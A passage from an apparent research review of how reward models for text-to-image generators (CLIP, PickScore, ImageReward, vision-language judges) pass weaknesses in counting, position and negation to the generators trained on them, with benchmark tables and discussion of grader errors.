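Su and colleagues made 37,444 CrossPairs from five existing datasets, without new images or human labels. For counting, they took photographs with a known number of objects and changed the number by one. For position, they reversed relations such as "left" and "right". For computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes, they swapped attributes between objects. One small dataset of colour pairings, with prompts such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid", guards against the text shortcut, because each caption is true of one image and false of the other. CrossPairs made up 24% of the training mix, and the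 rest was the same ImageRewardDB pairs as before.

The table compares the untuned Qwen3-2B with the two tuned versions. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Untuned | Human pairs only | Human pairs and CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices in ImageRewardDB | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| SugarCrepe, detail added | 98.2 | 93.7 | 97.5 |
| SugarCrepe, detail replaced | 94.2 | 88.1 | 92.8 |
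| SugarCrepe, details swapped | 93.4 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| CVBench, spatial relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| What'sUp, position | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CVBench, counting | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
| Average of the eight visual tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |

CrossPairs raised average visual accuracy from 78.4% to 85.3% without lowering preference accuracy, so learning to check an image against its prompt evidently didn't interfere with learning people's taste. On choices from Pick-a-Pic, which neither version had trained on, the scorer was slightly more accurate with CrossPairs (63.6%) than without it (63.2%).

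The average makes the recovery look more complete than it was, because much of the recovery comes from counting, where the new scorer is better than the untuned model. On the other six tests, CrossPairs regained about two-thirds of what preference tuning had lost. Accuracy on CVBench's spatial relations fell even further, although the training mix included thousands of pairs about position.

Su and colleagues also trained a version on the human pairs and the same five datasets, this time as ordinary questions and answers. It averaged 82.2% on the visual tests and predicted 65.2% of human choices. A little over half of the visual improvement therefore came from adding the data, and the rest from turning it into CrossPairs. The pairing made the most difference on What'sUp, where this version scored only 80.8%.

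Most of these tests use one image and two captions, like CrossPairs, so they could favour a scorer that had learned to spot false captions. In MJ-BENCH, described earlier, the scorer chooses between two images generated for one prompt, so spotting false captions doesn't help. On that test, CrossPairs raised accuracy on prompt adherence from 62.4% to 68.0%. The gains on counting (66.1% to 75.0%) and position (67.1% to 75.0%) are larger but come from few examples. The percentages correspond to about five more correct answers out of 56 for counting and six more out of 76 for position. The scorer also improved on pairs that differ in the action shown, although none of the CrossPairs targeted that skill.

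### The reply from architecture

Scorers trained on human choices have different weaknesses depending on the model they started from, so the choices aren't the whole problem. On What'sUp, PickScore is right 50.6% of the time and HPSv2 50.0%, about the same as guessing and as untuned CLIP. HPSv3, which learned from the same kind of labels but started from a vision-language model, is right 85.9% of the time. After preference tuning, it kept most of its base model's skill at this task, which the encoders never had.

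Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on ImageRewardDB, which also supplied the human pairs for Qwen3-2B, so the two scorers can be compared more closely. They predict human choices about equally well, at 65.1% and 66.3%, but on What'sUp, ImageReward scores 52.0% and the tuned Qwen3-2B scores 73.2%.

Comparing separate vectors doesn't fully explain the difference. ImageReward starts from BLIP, which can combine image and text features before producing a score, so unlike CLIP it isn't limited to a cosine. This may help explain why it scores 83.9% on SugarCrepe examples with swapped details, against 71.9% for CLIP, but it is still at chance on position. Both what a model learned before preference tuning and how it combines its inputs seem to matter, and Qwen3-2B differs from ImageReward in both.

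The starting model, or backbone, also affects how well a scorer learns human preferences. Xu and colleagues found that BLIP trained on 1,000 prompts predicted people's choices as well as CLIP trained on 8,000, with about 63% accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained scorers from three backbones under the same conditions. On HPDv3, accuracy was 63.5% with CLIP, 66.3% with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and 76.9% with a 7-billion-parameter version. But the smaller vision-language model did slightly worse than CLIP on three older datasets, so switching to a vision-language model doesn't always improve accuracy.

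A vision-language backbone doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its visual skill after tuning, either. Su and colleagues repeated their experiment with SmolVLM2, another small model. Tuning on human pairs lowered its What'sUp accuracy from 76.4% to 59.8%, not far above chance, and adding CrossPairs raised it only to 66.7%. Qwen3-2B had lost about as many points but started much higher.

The results for Qwen3-2B and ImageReward allow a direct comparison of the effects of architecture and data. The middle column below shows the gain from replacing ImageReward with a Qwen3-2B scorer trained only on human pairs. The last column shows how many percentage points CrossPairs then add.

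| Test | Changing the backbone | Adding CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|
| CVBench, spatial relations | +27.1 | −4.4 |
| What'sUp, position | +21.2 | +19.0 |
| Winoground | +10.0 | +4.8 |
| SugarCrepe, details swapped | +0.5 | +7.5 |
| CVBench, counting | +3.4 | +12.7 |
| CountBench | +19.5 | +7.3 |

Whether data or architecture matters more depends on the task. The backbone mattered more for spatial relations, while the data mattered more for CVBench's counting questions, where even the untuned Qwen3-2B had been weak. On What'sUp, the two mattered about equally. Su and colleagues' argument therefore holds best for developers who already have a capable vision-language model and want to tune it without losing its abilities.

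It is less clear whether better data could fix a scorer built on CLIP. Su and colleagues point out that CrossPairs would work with CLIP, because the method needs only a score, not a written answer, but they didn't train a CLIP scorer with it. Better data would probably help some skills more than others, since the retraining attempts described earlier helped a great deal with counting but little with telling left from right.

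## Same model, different judges: the direct comparisons

Hong et al. and Cai et al. trained copies of one model on different judges, but they mainly measured realism and gender balance. The same design can test whether a judge that can't count or place objects produces a student with the same weakness. If weaknesses pass from judge to student, the students should differ most in the skills where their judges differ most.

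### Six judges and an early generator

In 2024, Chen and colleagues used DPO to train copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on labels from six judges. Five were generative models, and the sixth was the preference-tuned scorer HPSv2.1. Each judge labelled 4,200 pairs for prompt adherence and 1,200 for safety. People then ranked the trained models' images for 100 prompts in each area, with 1 as the best rank. The table shows these ranks beside the judges' accuracy on pairs from MJ-BENCH, excluding ties.

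| Judge | Judge's accuracy, safety | Student's rank, safety | Judge's accuracy, prompt adherence | Student's rank, prompt adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 1.89 | 62.5% | 2.50 |
| GPT-4V | 97.6% | 1.94 | 67.0% | 2.68 |
| Gemini Ultra | 95.1% | 1.64 | 69.0% | 2.54 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.9% | 2.10 | 55.9% | 2.62 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.5 | 60.0% | 2.35 | 67.6% | 3.05 |
| HPSv2.1 | 41.3% | 2.39 | 70.1% | 2.35 |

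HPSv2.1 produced the best student for prompt adherence and the worst for safety. The students' safety ranking closely follows the judges' accuracy on safety. The three judges that were right at least 95% of the time trained the three safest students, while HPSv2.1 scored the unsafe image higher more often than not. Chen and colleagues told the generative judges to look for harmful content, but HPSv2.1 takes no instructions and only scores an image against its prompt. About three in ten of the safety pairs also had prompts written to get a judge to choose the unsafe image.

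On prompt adherence, the judges' accuracy varied much less and was a poor predictor of how well their students did. InternVL was one of the more accurate judges but trained the worst student, perhaps because its choices depended so heavily on which image was shown first. The lead of HPSv2.1's student also depended on the random noise from which the images were generated. It ranked first when the students started from different noise, but when they all started from the same noise, it ranked (2.21) slightly behind those trained on Gemini Ultra (2.15) and GPT-4o (2.16). The six ranks average 2.6, but would average 3.5 without ties, so people must often have ranked students as equal.

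The result shows that a CLIP scorer tuned on human choices could compete with the generative judges of 2024. We can't tell from it how an embedding judge would have done, because none of the six judges was plain CLIP. Chen and colleagues left the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 out of the ranking, so even the least safe trained model may have been safer than the model it started from.

The training method also mattered. For three of the judges, Chen and colleagues also trained students with DDPO, the reinforcement learning method from Black and colleagues. In a joint ranking, where lower is better, the students trained with GPT-4o as judge had an average rank of 2.20 with DPO and 2.28 with DDPO. With Claude 3 Opus as judge, the averages were 3.00 and 5.17.

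### Number and position under six rewards

In *SpatialReward*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a newer student, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with Flow-GRPO on six different rewards. Every run used the same 100,000 prompts about spatial relations, the same settings and groups of 24 images. The paper reports results for number and position separately.

One reward came from SpatialReward, a judge that Zhou and colleagues built to check positions. Another came from a text-recognition program, which reads only the words in an image. The text-recognition reward is a useful baseline because any improvement in positioning it produces must come from something other than judging position.

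The first two columns below show the judges' accuracy in Su and colleagues' tests with one image and two prompts, which draw on the CVBench counting questions and the What'sUp photographs. Guessing gives 50%. The other columns show the students' scores on GenEval, where 1 is perfect.

| Reward | Judge, counting | Judge, position | Student, two objects | Student, counting | Student, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
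| None | – | – | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Text recognition | – | – | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| PickScore | 52.8% | 50.6% | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ImageReward | 55.6% | 52.0% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.5% | 74.9% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70.5% | 97.0% | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| SpatialReward | – | – | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Students did not simply copy their judges' weaknesses, since the scores for judges and students did not rise together. Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate judge on both skills, yet its student came last on both and did worse than before training. ImageReward was close to chance on position, but its student improved from 0.28 to 0.70.

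The PickScore results fit the theory better. As with Luo and colleagues' student, dividing the position score by the two-object score gives a rough estimate of how often the arrangement was right when both objects were there. This share was 35% before training, 33% after training on PickScore and 38% after training on the text-recognition reward. PickScore can't tell left from right, and its student learned to draw both objects without learning where to put them. Kao and colleagues' PickScore-trained student also changed little on relations.

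By the same estimate, ImageReward raised the share to 76%, and its test results don't explain why. On MJ-BENCH's spatial pairs, where the judge compares two generated images, ImageReward got 57.9% right and PickScore 59.2%. Earlier sections showed that a judge only slightly better than chance can teach a skill, but that doesn't explain the difference here, because PickScore did about as well and taught almost nothing about position. ImageReward processes image and text together before scoring, which may help it on generated images in ways that these tests miss.

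The counting results make more sense when the judges compare generated images. PickScore got 67.9% of MJ-BENCH's counting pairs right and ImageReward 53.6%. The counting score of PickScore's student rose from 0.59 to 0.77, while that of ImageReward's student fell to 0.52. Even if PickScore picks many of those images by their looks, its student learned to count better. Two judges are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest testing a judge on the kind of choice it will make in training. A judge doesn't need tuning on human preferences to produce this kind of gain, since the student that Luo and colleagues trained on plain CLIP also got better at counting.

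The poor result for Qwen2.5-VL is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues don't specify the size or output format of their Qwen baseline, so it may differ from the judge that Su and colleagues tested. Frequent ties would have weakened the training signal, but that alone would not explain why the student became much worse at drawing two objects. The student may have learned to produce images that the judge overrated. Each reward was tested in only one run, so the result could also be partly due to chance.

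### What repairing a judge does

Zhou and colleagues believed that vision-language models can't reliably check positions without help. Their judge first uses a fine-tuned language model to break the prompt into separate requirements, such as a dog, a sofa and the relation "left of". Object detectors then find each object and draw a box around it. Finally, Qwen2.5-VL uses the boxes and the results of the earlier checks to reason step by step about whether the relation holds.

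For number, the detectors give a score of

exp(−|drawn − requested|)

For the prompt "four stop signs", a picture of five signs scores 0.37 and a picture of six scores 0.14. Liu and colleagues' rule would give 0.75 and 0.50, so this rule separates a correct count from a near miss much more sharply.

The student trained on SpatialReward scored 0.98 on position, and an estimated 99% of its arrangements were correct. Position improved more than any other GenEval task, although it also had the most room for improvement. The student trained on UnifiedReward was slightly better at counting. The repair therefore helped most with the skill it targeted, as one would expect if students learn what their judges can check.

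Some of that gain may come from the grading, because GenEval also uses object detectors. Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark, SpatRelBench, covers a wider range of skills. On complex relations among several objects, SpatialReward's student had a much smaller lead there, scoring 0.43 against 0.40 for UnifiedReward's student. The score before training was 0.22. The students differed most clearly on which way objects face. SpatialReward checks this with a dedicated model, and its student improved from 0.07 to 0.26, while the students trained on the other rewards scored between 0.06 and 0.12.

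Zhou and colleagues also trained students with parts of the judge removed. Removing the detectors lowered the student's overall GenEval score from 95.2% to 70.3%, slightly above the untrained model's 67%. Removing the step-by-step reasoning lowered the score only to 94.2%. Most of the benefit on GenEval therefore came from the detectors, and the low score without them is consistent with the finding that Qwen2.5-VL failed as a judge on its own.

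Training data can also improve a judge. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* trains its scorer, SpatialScore, on pairs of preferred and rejected images. SpatialScore is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an added layer that outputs one number.

Su and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison of this kind with their two Qwen3-2B scorers. They trained one only on human choices and the other on human choices plus CrossPairs. The second was better at checking images but no better at predicting human choices.

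They used each version to train two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SANA, with DiffusionNFT. This method compares images sampled for the same prompt and moves the student towards those with higher scores. The prompts came from Pick-a-Pic, so the students were not trained on GenEval's prompts.

With CrossPairs, the Stable Diffusion student reached 61.5% on GenEval after 50 rounds. Without them, its score fell from about 46% after 10 rounds to about 39% after 50. SANA reached about 56% with CrossPairs and did not improve without them. An automatic predictor gave the two Stable Diffusion students the same average score for attractiveness (6.42), so the gain in accuracy did not make the images less attractive.

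This result comes closer to an inherited blind spot than the earlier experiments did. The student became less accurate as training went on, and labels from a better judge prevented the decline. The two judges had the same architecture, human labels and accuracy on human choices. However, Su and colleagues had the students generate images with few steps and without a common technique for improving prompt adherence, which kept the starting quality low. A stronger setup might have shown a smaller difference.

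The GenEval score combines several skills, so Su and colleagues also tested the Stable Diffusion students separately on colour, position and number, using 300 prompts for each from another benchmark, T2I-CompBench. The scorer with CrossPairs produced the student with the highest average score. Its lead was small on colour and largest on position and number, the two skills that most of the CrossPairs targeted. The student trained without CrossPairs did worse on all three. An object detector graded position and number, so the improvement on those two skills doesn't depend on a grader that resembles the judge.

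Visual accuracy does not fully explain these results. Even without CrossPairs, the scorer averaged 78.4% on visual tests, higher than CLIP, ImageReward or HPSv3. Yet its Stable Diffusion student ended more than 20 points behind the student of the version with CrossPairs, while Su and colleagues put the average lead over existing judges at only 5.5%. Some of the less accurate judges therefore probably trained better students. As with Qwen2.5-VL, a judge's accuracy on fixed test images is a poor predictor of what happens once a student learns to produce images that the judge scores highly.

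### Choosing images and training on them

Su and colleagues also tested best-of-n selection, generating 50 images for each GenEval prompt and using eight judges to pick from them. They used two fast generators, SD-Turbo and the stronger FLUX.1-Schnell. The table gives the percentage of correct images among the judges' picks from 4 and from 50 candidates, next to each judge's average on the visual tests.

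| Judge | Visual tests | SD-Turbo, 4 | SD-Turbo, 50 | FLUX, 4 | FLUX, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.2 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 70.8 | 75.7 |
| PickScore | 63.8 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| HPSv2 | 66.3 | 52.9 | 57.9 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
| ImageReward | 68.5 | 54.9 | 61.2 | 71.1 | 74.9 |
| HPSv3 | 76.5 | 53.7 | 62.4 | 71.2 | 75.5 |
| UnifiedReward | 77.2 | 54.8 | 62.0 | 70.9 | 74.5 |
| VQAScore | 79.2 | 53.8 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 75.3 |
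| Qwen3-2B with CrossPairs | 85.3 | 55.4 | 64.5 | 71.8 | 78.1 |

The most accurate judge picked correct images most often in every column, and on SD-Turbo the judges built on vision-language models generally beat the encoders. With only four candidates to choose from, however, all eight judges were within 2.5 points of one another, so a judge's weaknesses had little effect.

With 50 candidates on FLUX, CLIP narrowly beat HPSv3 and VQAScore, which is surprising given its poor results on position. It also beat PickScore by 4.1 points and HPSv2 by 3.9, although both began as CLIP models. On SD-Turbo, PickScore and HPSv2 did better than CLIP. Differences between the generators could explain this reversal. A weak generator's incorrect images are often also ugly, so a judge that favors attractive images will reject them. A stronger generator makes attractive mistakes, so the same judge may prefer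 the wrong image. Su and colleagues did not test this explanation.

More candidates don't always help a weak judge. On SD-Turbo, CLIP's picks were correct 57.8% of the time with 30 or 40 candidates but 57.3% with all 50. A larger pool is more likely to include a correct image, but also an incorrect one that the judge overrates. The drop is small and comes from a single set of 50 images per prompt, so it could be chance.

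For SANA, the CrossPairs scorer exceeded 80% with 40 candidates, about 4 points ahead of the next-best judge. For Bagel, a stronger generator to begin with, it reached about 83% with 50 candidates, roughly level with HPSv3. The ranking of the other judges also changed between generators. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that works well with one generator will work equally well with another.

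Adding CrossPairs had only a small effect on selection, and the effect was not consistent across generators and numbers of candidates. In a repeat with SmolVLM2 and 50 FLUX images to pick from, it raised the accuracy of the picks from 72.1% to 73.7%. But in reinforcement learning, adding CrossPairs to Qwen3-2B made a difference of more than 20 points.

Training, unlike selection, makes the images the judge prefers more common each round, so the next round starts from a different set. A small error in the judge's ranking can push the student in the same direction every time. Testing best-of-n selection takes little compute, but it may therefore miss a problem that becomes obvious after training.

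In Bhatnagar's selection test, a vision-language model beat CLIPScore and PickScore, but the Qwen2.5-VL judge that damaged Zhou and colleagues' student model was also a vision-language model.

### When the score rises and the images get worse

Models trained on different judges can also fail in the same way. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, a recent image generator, separately on PickScore and on a much larger scorer of their own. They built this scorer on Qwen3.6-27B and trained it on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from different generators. In both cases, the judge's score kept rising during training, while the actual quality of the images soon levelled off and then fell.

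The larger scorer still failed in this way, despite having a stronger base model and several times as many human choices as HPSv3. Ban and colleagues blame the labels, arguing that votes capture general appeal well but contain little information about less common requirements, such as whether every requested object is present. This supports the view that more human choices of the same kind won't fix a judge's blind spots.

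Some of the damage was specific to the judges' preferences. Ban and colleagues found that students added unrequested, garbled text or drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt called for a cartoon. Su and colleagues saw a similar drift in a student trained on HPSv3. When prompted for a flat vector logo on a white background, it produced a realistic portrait on a black background. The judge's preference for realistic faces had apparently outweighed the prompt.

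To correct this, Ban and colleagues added judges with narrower tasks. A language model turned 10,000 training prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions about what each picture should contain, and a vision-language model answered them during training. Further questions covered what the picture should leave out. The program standardised the preference, content and omission scores separately before adding them, so that none could dominate just because of its scale.

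Separate detectors checked for known forms of reward hacking. When a detector found one, the program cancelled any positive preference score for that image. Images without the fault received no bonus, so the student could not get extra reward by learning to satisfy the detector. To check for the drift towards realism, the detector compared the student's image with the original model's image for the same prompt, viewing the pair in both orders.

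With the combined reward, FLUX.2-dev rose 69 points on Arena's public ranking, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original model. Ban and colleagues changed several parts of the training at once, so the result doesn't show how much each judge contributed. The gain fits Hong and colleagues' finding that a second judge can correct faults the first one misses.

### Negation

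These comparisons don't test the error that a student seems most likely to inherit, which is drawing something the prompt says to leave out. GenEval has no prompts of this kind, and neither do the three areas of T2I-CompBench that Su and colleagues used. A student could therefore get worse at "a kitchen with no toaster" while its scores on these tests improved.

| Property | Weakness in the judge | Result in the student |
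|---|---|---|
| Number | CLIP and PickScore are close to chance on difficult counting questions | Students trained on either one improved |
| Position | PickScore and ImageReward are close to chance on What'sUp | PickScore's student hardly changed, while ImageReward's improved greatly |
| Negation | CLIP tends to favour captions that name an object in the image, even to deny it | GenEval and T2I-CompBench's colour, position and number prompts do not measure it |

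Some newer judges treat exclusions as separate requirements, so an encoder doesn't have to process the word "no". SpatialReward lists what an image should not contain and subtracts points when it appears. When Zhou and colleagues removed this penalty, their student's GenEval score fell from 95.2% to 90.5%. They think the penalty limits reward hacking, which would explain why it helps even on prompts without a negation.

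Ban and colleagues go further, with about 26,000 questions on what images should leave out. Some cover explicit instructions, and others cover what a prompt only implies, such as leaving extra objects out of a picture meant to be minimalist. They apply these questions only when the prompt seems to call for a strict reading, because some additions are reasonable, such as a woman on a country road in an Impressionist landscape. A classifier makes that decision, and it agreed with human labels 89.5% of the time, so it is another possible source of errors in the labels.

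### Encoders trained on generative judges

Contrastive encoders can also learn from generative judges. In *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences*, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2026) trained copies of CLIP to reproduce how judges including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 rate the similarity of two images. This could make a slow judge's ratings available through a fast encoder.

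In the main experiment, a judge looked at two photographs of dogs and rated their similarity with a single digit. Where the judge's output probabilities were available, the score was the average of the possible digits, weighted by their probability:

s = Σ v · p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of the digit v. For each small group of photographs, these scores form a table covering every pair. Ratings made one pair at a time can contradict each other in ways that no set of vectors could reproduce, so the program first adjusts the table to remove the contradictions. It then trains CLIP to produce image vectors with the same pattern of similarities. A further term in the loss keeps CLIP's matching of images and text close to the original.

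Ghiasvand and colleagues trained one student on each of six judges, then tested every student against every judge on new pairs of photographs. Rank correlations between a student and its own judge ran from 0.76 to 0.84, while untrained CLIP reached at most 0.29. Five of the six judges agreed most closely with their own student, so the students had learned some of what was particular to their judges.

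However, most of what the students learned was common to all the judges. Their agreement with judges they had not trained on ranged from 0.65 to 0.80. Gemma 4 12B was the most unusual judge, since its own student agreed with it at 0.77 and no other student exceeded 0.68. Gemma's student was also the worst at finding photographs of the same breed among breeds left out of training. It scored 55.9, compared with 58.2 to 59.7 for the other students and 22.1 for untrained CLIP. These scores are based on breed labels, so they don't depend on any judge's opinion.

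Changing the question had a much larger effect than changing the judge. Ghiasvand and colleagues kept the photographs the same and asked one judge about breed, colour and lighting, pose, coat texture or background, then trained a separate encoder on each set of answers. Each encoder agreed best with the judge on the property it was trained on, but agreement also rose on related properties. Training on breed, for example, raised agreement about coat texture by 0.53.

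Training on breed also lowered agreement about pose by 0.25, but nearly all of that loss could have come from the training itself rather than from the judge's attention to breed. When Ghiasvand and colleagues trained an encoder on the breed scores in shuffled order, which contained no useful information about any property, its agreement about pose fell by 0.23.

None of the image-generator comparisons by Chen, Zhou and Su and their colleagues includes a student trained on shuffled scores. The closest substitute is Zhou and colleagues' text-recognition reward, which left performance on counting unchanged and slightly improved performance on position.

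## Telling an inherited blind spot from one the model already had

If a student model still draws five stop signs instead of four after training on CLIP's labels, it may not have learned the error from those labels. The error may come from a CLIP encoder inside the student, the benchmark may have scored the image incorrectly, or a general change in image quality may have affected the score.

### Captioning models with a CLIP encoder inside

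Ouali and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM-v2 on CLIP's rankings of captions. Both models process images with a frozen encoder, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. If that encoder discards a detail, better labels cannot restore it, so the resulting blind spot is one the model already had rather than one it inherited from the rankings.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) argues that such losses matter. The researchers looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model had to answer both questions about a pair correctly to get credit, and LLaVA-1.5 scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

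The researchers then sorted the questions into nine kinds of detail, including number and position. Across the nine, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7, which they took as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses carry over. But nine points are few, and some details may be hard for any model. Their other experiment gives stronger evidence. When they retrained LLaVA with some of CLIP's features replaced by DINOv2's, it answered more of the questions correctly, so the encoder had evidently been limiting LLaVA's accuracy.

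Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, found that CLIP's encoder limits models much less on position. They compared CLIP with other models that use the same frozen encoder, on What'sUp photographs that differ only in where an object stands, a test where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Left or right | On or under |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, by cosine | 49.0% | 61.7% |
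| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.6% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained by Li and colleagues | 84.5% | 76.2% |
| The same, with only CLIP's summary of the whole image | 44.2% | 54.4% |

LLaVA-1.5 did no better than CLIP without the 576 patch features it normally receives for each image. Training data doesn't explain why it normally does better, because CLIP stayed at 50.5% on left and right after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on LLaVA's data with reversed captions added. When they scored LLaVA-1.5 by its probability of answering "yes" on the image pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, it got 36.0% of pairs right, against 14.0% for CLIP.

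Later studies also trace much of the problem to stages after the encoder. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the model had encoded the evidence it needed but failed to use it. The study tested attributes such as colour, material and shape, so the shares could differ for number. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL hardly reacted to a change in the image. For each of six models, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's features detected the change 72% to 79% of the time, but the model changed its answer on at most about one sample in eight. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) found that the language model can largely make up for weakened image features.

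A shared encoder can therefore contribute to a shared weakness but does not guarantee one. Researchers can check whether the encoder discards the relevant information by training a classifier on the student's image features. If the classifier can tell images of four signs from images of five, the encoder has kept that information, and better labels might teach the student to use it.

One captioning result does look like harm from the judge and student sharing an encoder. Of the four encoders that ranked captions for MobileVLM-v2 1.7B, only CLIP ViT-L/14, which the student also uses, lowered the student's AMBER score. But ViT-L/14 may be a weaker judge than the other three. Its labels did raise the student's accuracy at naming the main object in a photograph from 33.9% to 42.3%, close to the 43.7% to 44.2% that the other judges produced. Repeating the experiment on a student with a SigLIP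 encoder would help separate the two explanations. If sharing is the problem, ViT-L/14 should do less harm to that student and SigLIP should do more.

### Image generators that read prompts through CLIP

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the student in Chen and colleagues' comparison of six judges, encodes its prompts with the text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) tested the model without preference training. It drew the right number of objects 35% of the time and the right arrangement 4%. They also tested five successive versions of Stable Diffusion 1 and found that further training brought little improvement after the second. Version 2.0, which has a larger CLIP text encoder trained on different data, scored 48% on counting but only 6% on arrangement. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the new encoder may explain the improvement.

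Newer student models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev also use CLIP to process prompts, as *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes.

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, work out how a text encoder can limit a generator. Let e₁ and e₂ be the embeddings of two prompts, and let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the generator gives to any set of images under the two prompts. Their proof shows that

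D ≤ L √T · ‖e₁ − e₂‖

where T is the length of the process that turns noise into an image, and L limits how strongly each step can respond to a change in the embedding. If "nurse" lies close enough to "woman nurse", the generator must draw almost the same images for both.

Their subject is gender, but the bound also applies to position. Suppose the generator puts the dog on the left in a share p of its images for "a dog to the left of a sofa", and in a share q for "a dog to the right of a sofa". Since p − q can't exceed D, its average accuracy over the two prompts satisfies

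½ [ p + (1 − q) ] ≤ ½ (1 + D)

With D = 0.1, the generator is right at most 55% of the time. Labels from a better judge could still help by making the generator more sensitive to the small difference between the embeddings, which would raise L. Kuchlous and colleagues say the closeness their theorem requires is an extremely strong condition, so the bound may apply to few real prompts.

They therefore also trained a small generator from scratch on balanced images of nurses, philosophers and people in general, but with embeddings that placed "nurse" nearer to "woman" and "philosopher" nearer to "man". Most of the nurses it generated were women and most of the philosophers were men, while images of people in general were split about evenly between women and men. No judge took part and the training images were balanced, so the bias came from the embeddings. They did not test whether embeddings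 cause errors in number or negation in the same way.

### What GenEval and T2I-CompBench can miss

A grader with the same weakness as the judge would miss the student's errors. CLIP's cosine score, for example, can miss counting errors. Ghosh and colleagues report nearly equal average CLIP scores for two generators (36.7 for Stable Diffusion XL and 36.5 for IF-XL), although IF-XL drew the right number of objects 66% of the time and Stable Diffusion XL only 39%.

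GenEval avoids this for number and position by using an object detector trained on COCO photographs. Its 80 counting prompts specify two, three or four objects of one kind. The detector draws a box around each object it finds, and the image passes if the number of boxes is right. For counting, the program ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.9, because the detector otherwise finds too many objects. The 100 position prompts name two objects, and the program compares the centres of their boxes. The centres must be a minimum distance apart before one object counts as left of, right of, above or below the other.

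In 2023 this procedure agreed with people on 83% of images, while two people agreed on 88%. On counting, it agreed with people 22 points more often than a CLIP score did. T2I-CompBench also uses specialised models, including object detectors and image-text matching models. According to Kamath and colleagues, such methods work poorly when an image must be interpreted flexibly, for example when an unusual camera angle changes how a spatial relation looks.

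GenEval has become less accurate as generators have improved. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgments of images from eight generators, with three people judging each image. These are some of the overall scores, all without rewritten prompts:

| Generator | GenEval's detector and CLIP | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
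| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval ranks Gemini below Bagel, although people rate Gemini 5.4 points higher. In one of Bagel's images, GenEval's detector mistook a correctly placed toothbrush for a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO appear in bathrooms and birds appear in the sky. GenEval can also fail an image of a suitcase under a table because the bounding boxes of the two objects overlap too much.

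In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. The two judges disagreed on counting and position as well as colour. The check covered only failed images, so it can't measure how many wrong images GenEval passed.

A judge could distort comparisons between students by changing the style of their images. If one reward leads to plain, centred objects and another to dramatic scenes, the detector may be more reliable on the plain images and give that student a higher score for the same accuracy. Kamath and colleagues compared released generators rather than copies trained on different judges, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could matter most when students' scores differ by only a few points.

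Replacing the detector with a vision-language model brings different risks. GenEval 2 scores images by querying Qwen3-VL about each object, attribute and relation separately. Its scores track human judgment well overall, but on actions such as "chasing" they average 31.4% for the four generators that Kamath and colleagues call state-of-the-art, compared with 65.0% from people. A Qwen grader might also favour students trained by a Qwen judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) partly guards against this by having InternVL3.5, from another model family, answer the same questions as its Qwen grader.

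### When better images look like a new skill

In Luo and colleagues' experiment with CLIP, part of the gain in position score probably came from drawing both objects more often. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has even more room for such a gain, because it drew both objects for only 38% of GenEval's simpler two-object prompts. Its position score of 4% would therefore have been low however well it followed words like "left".

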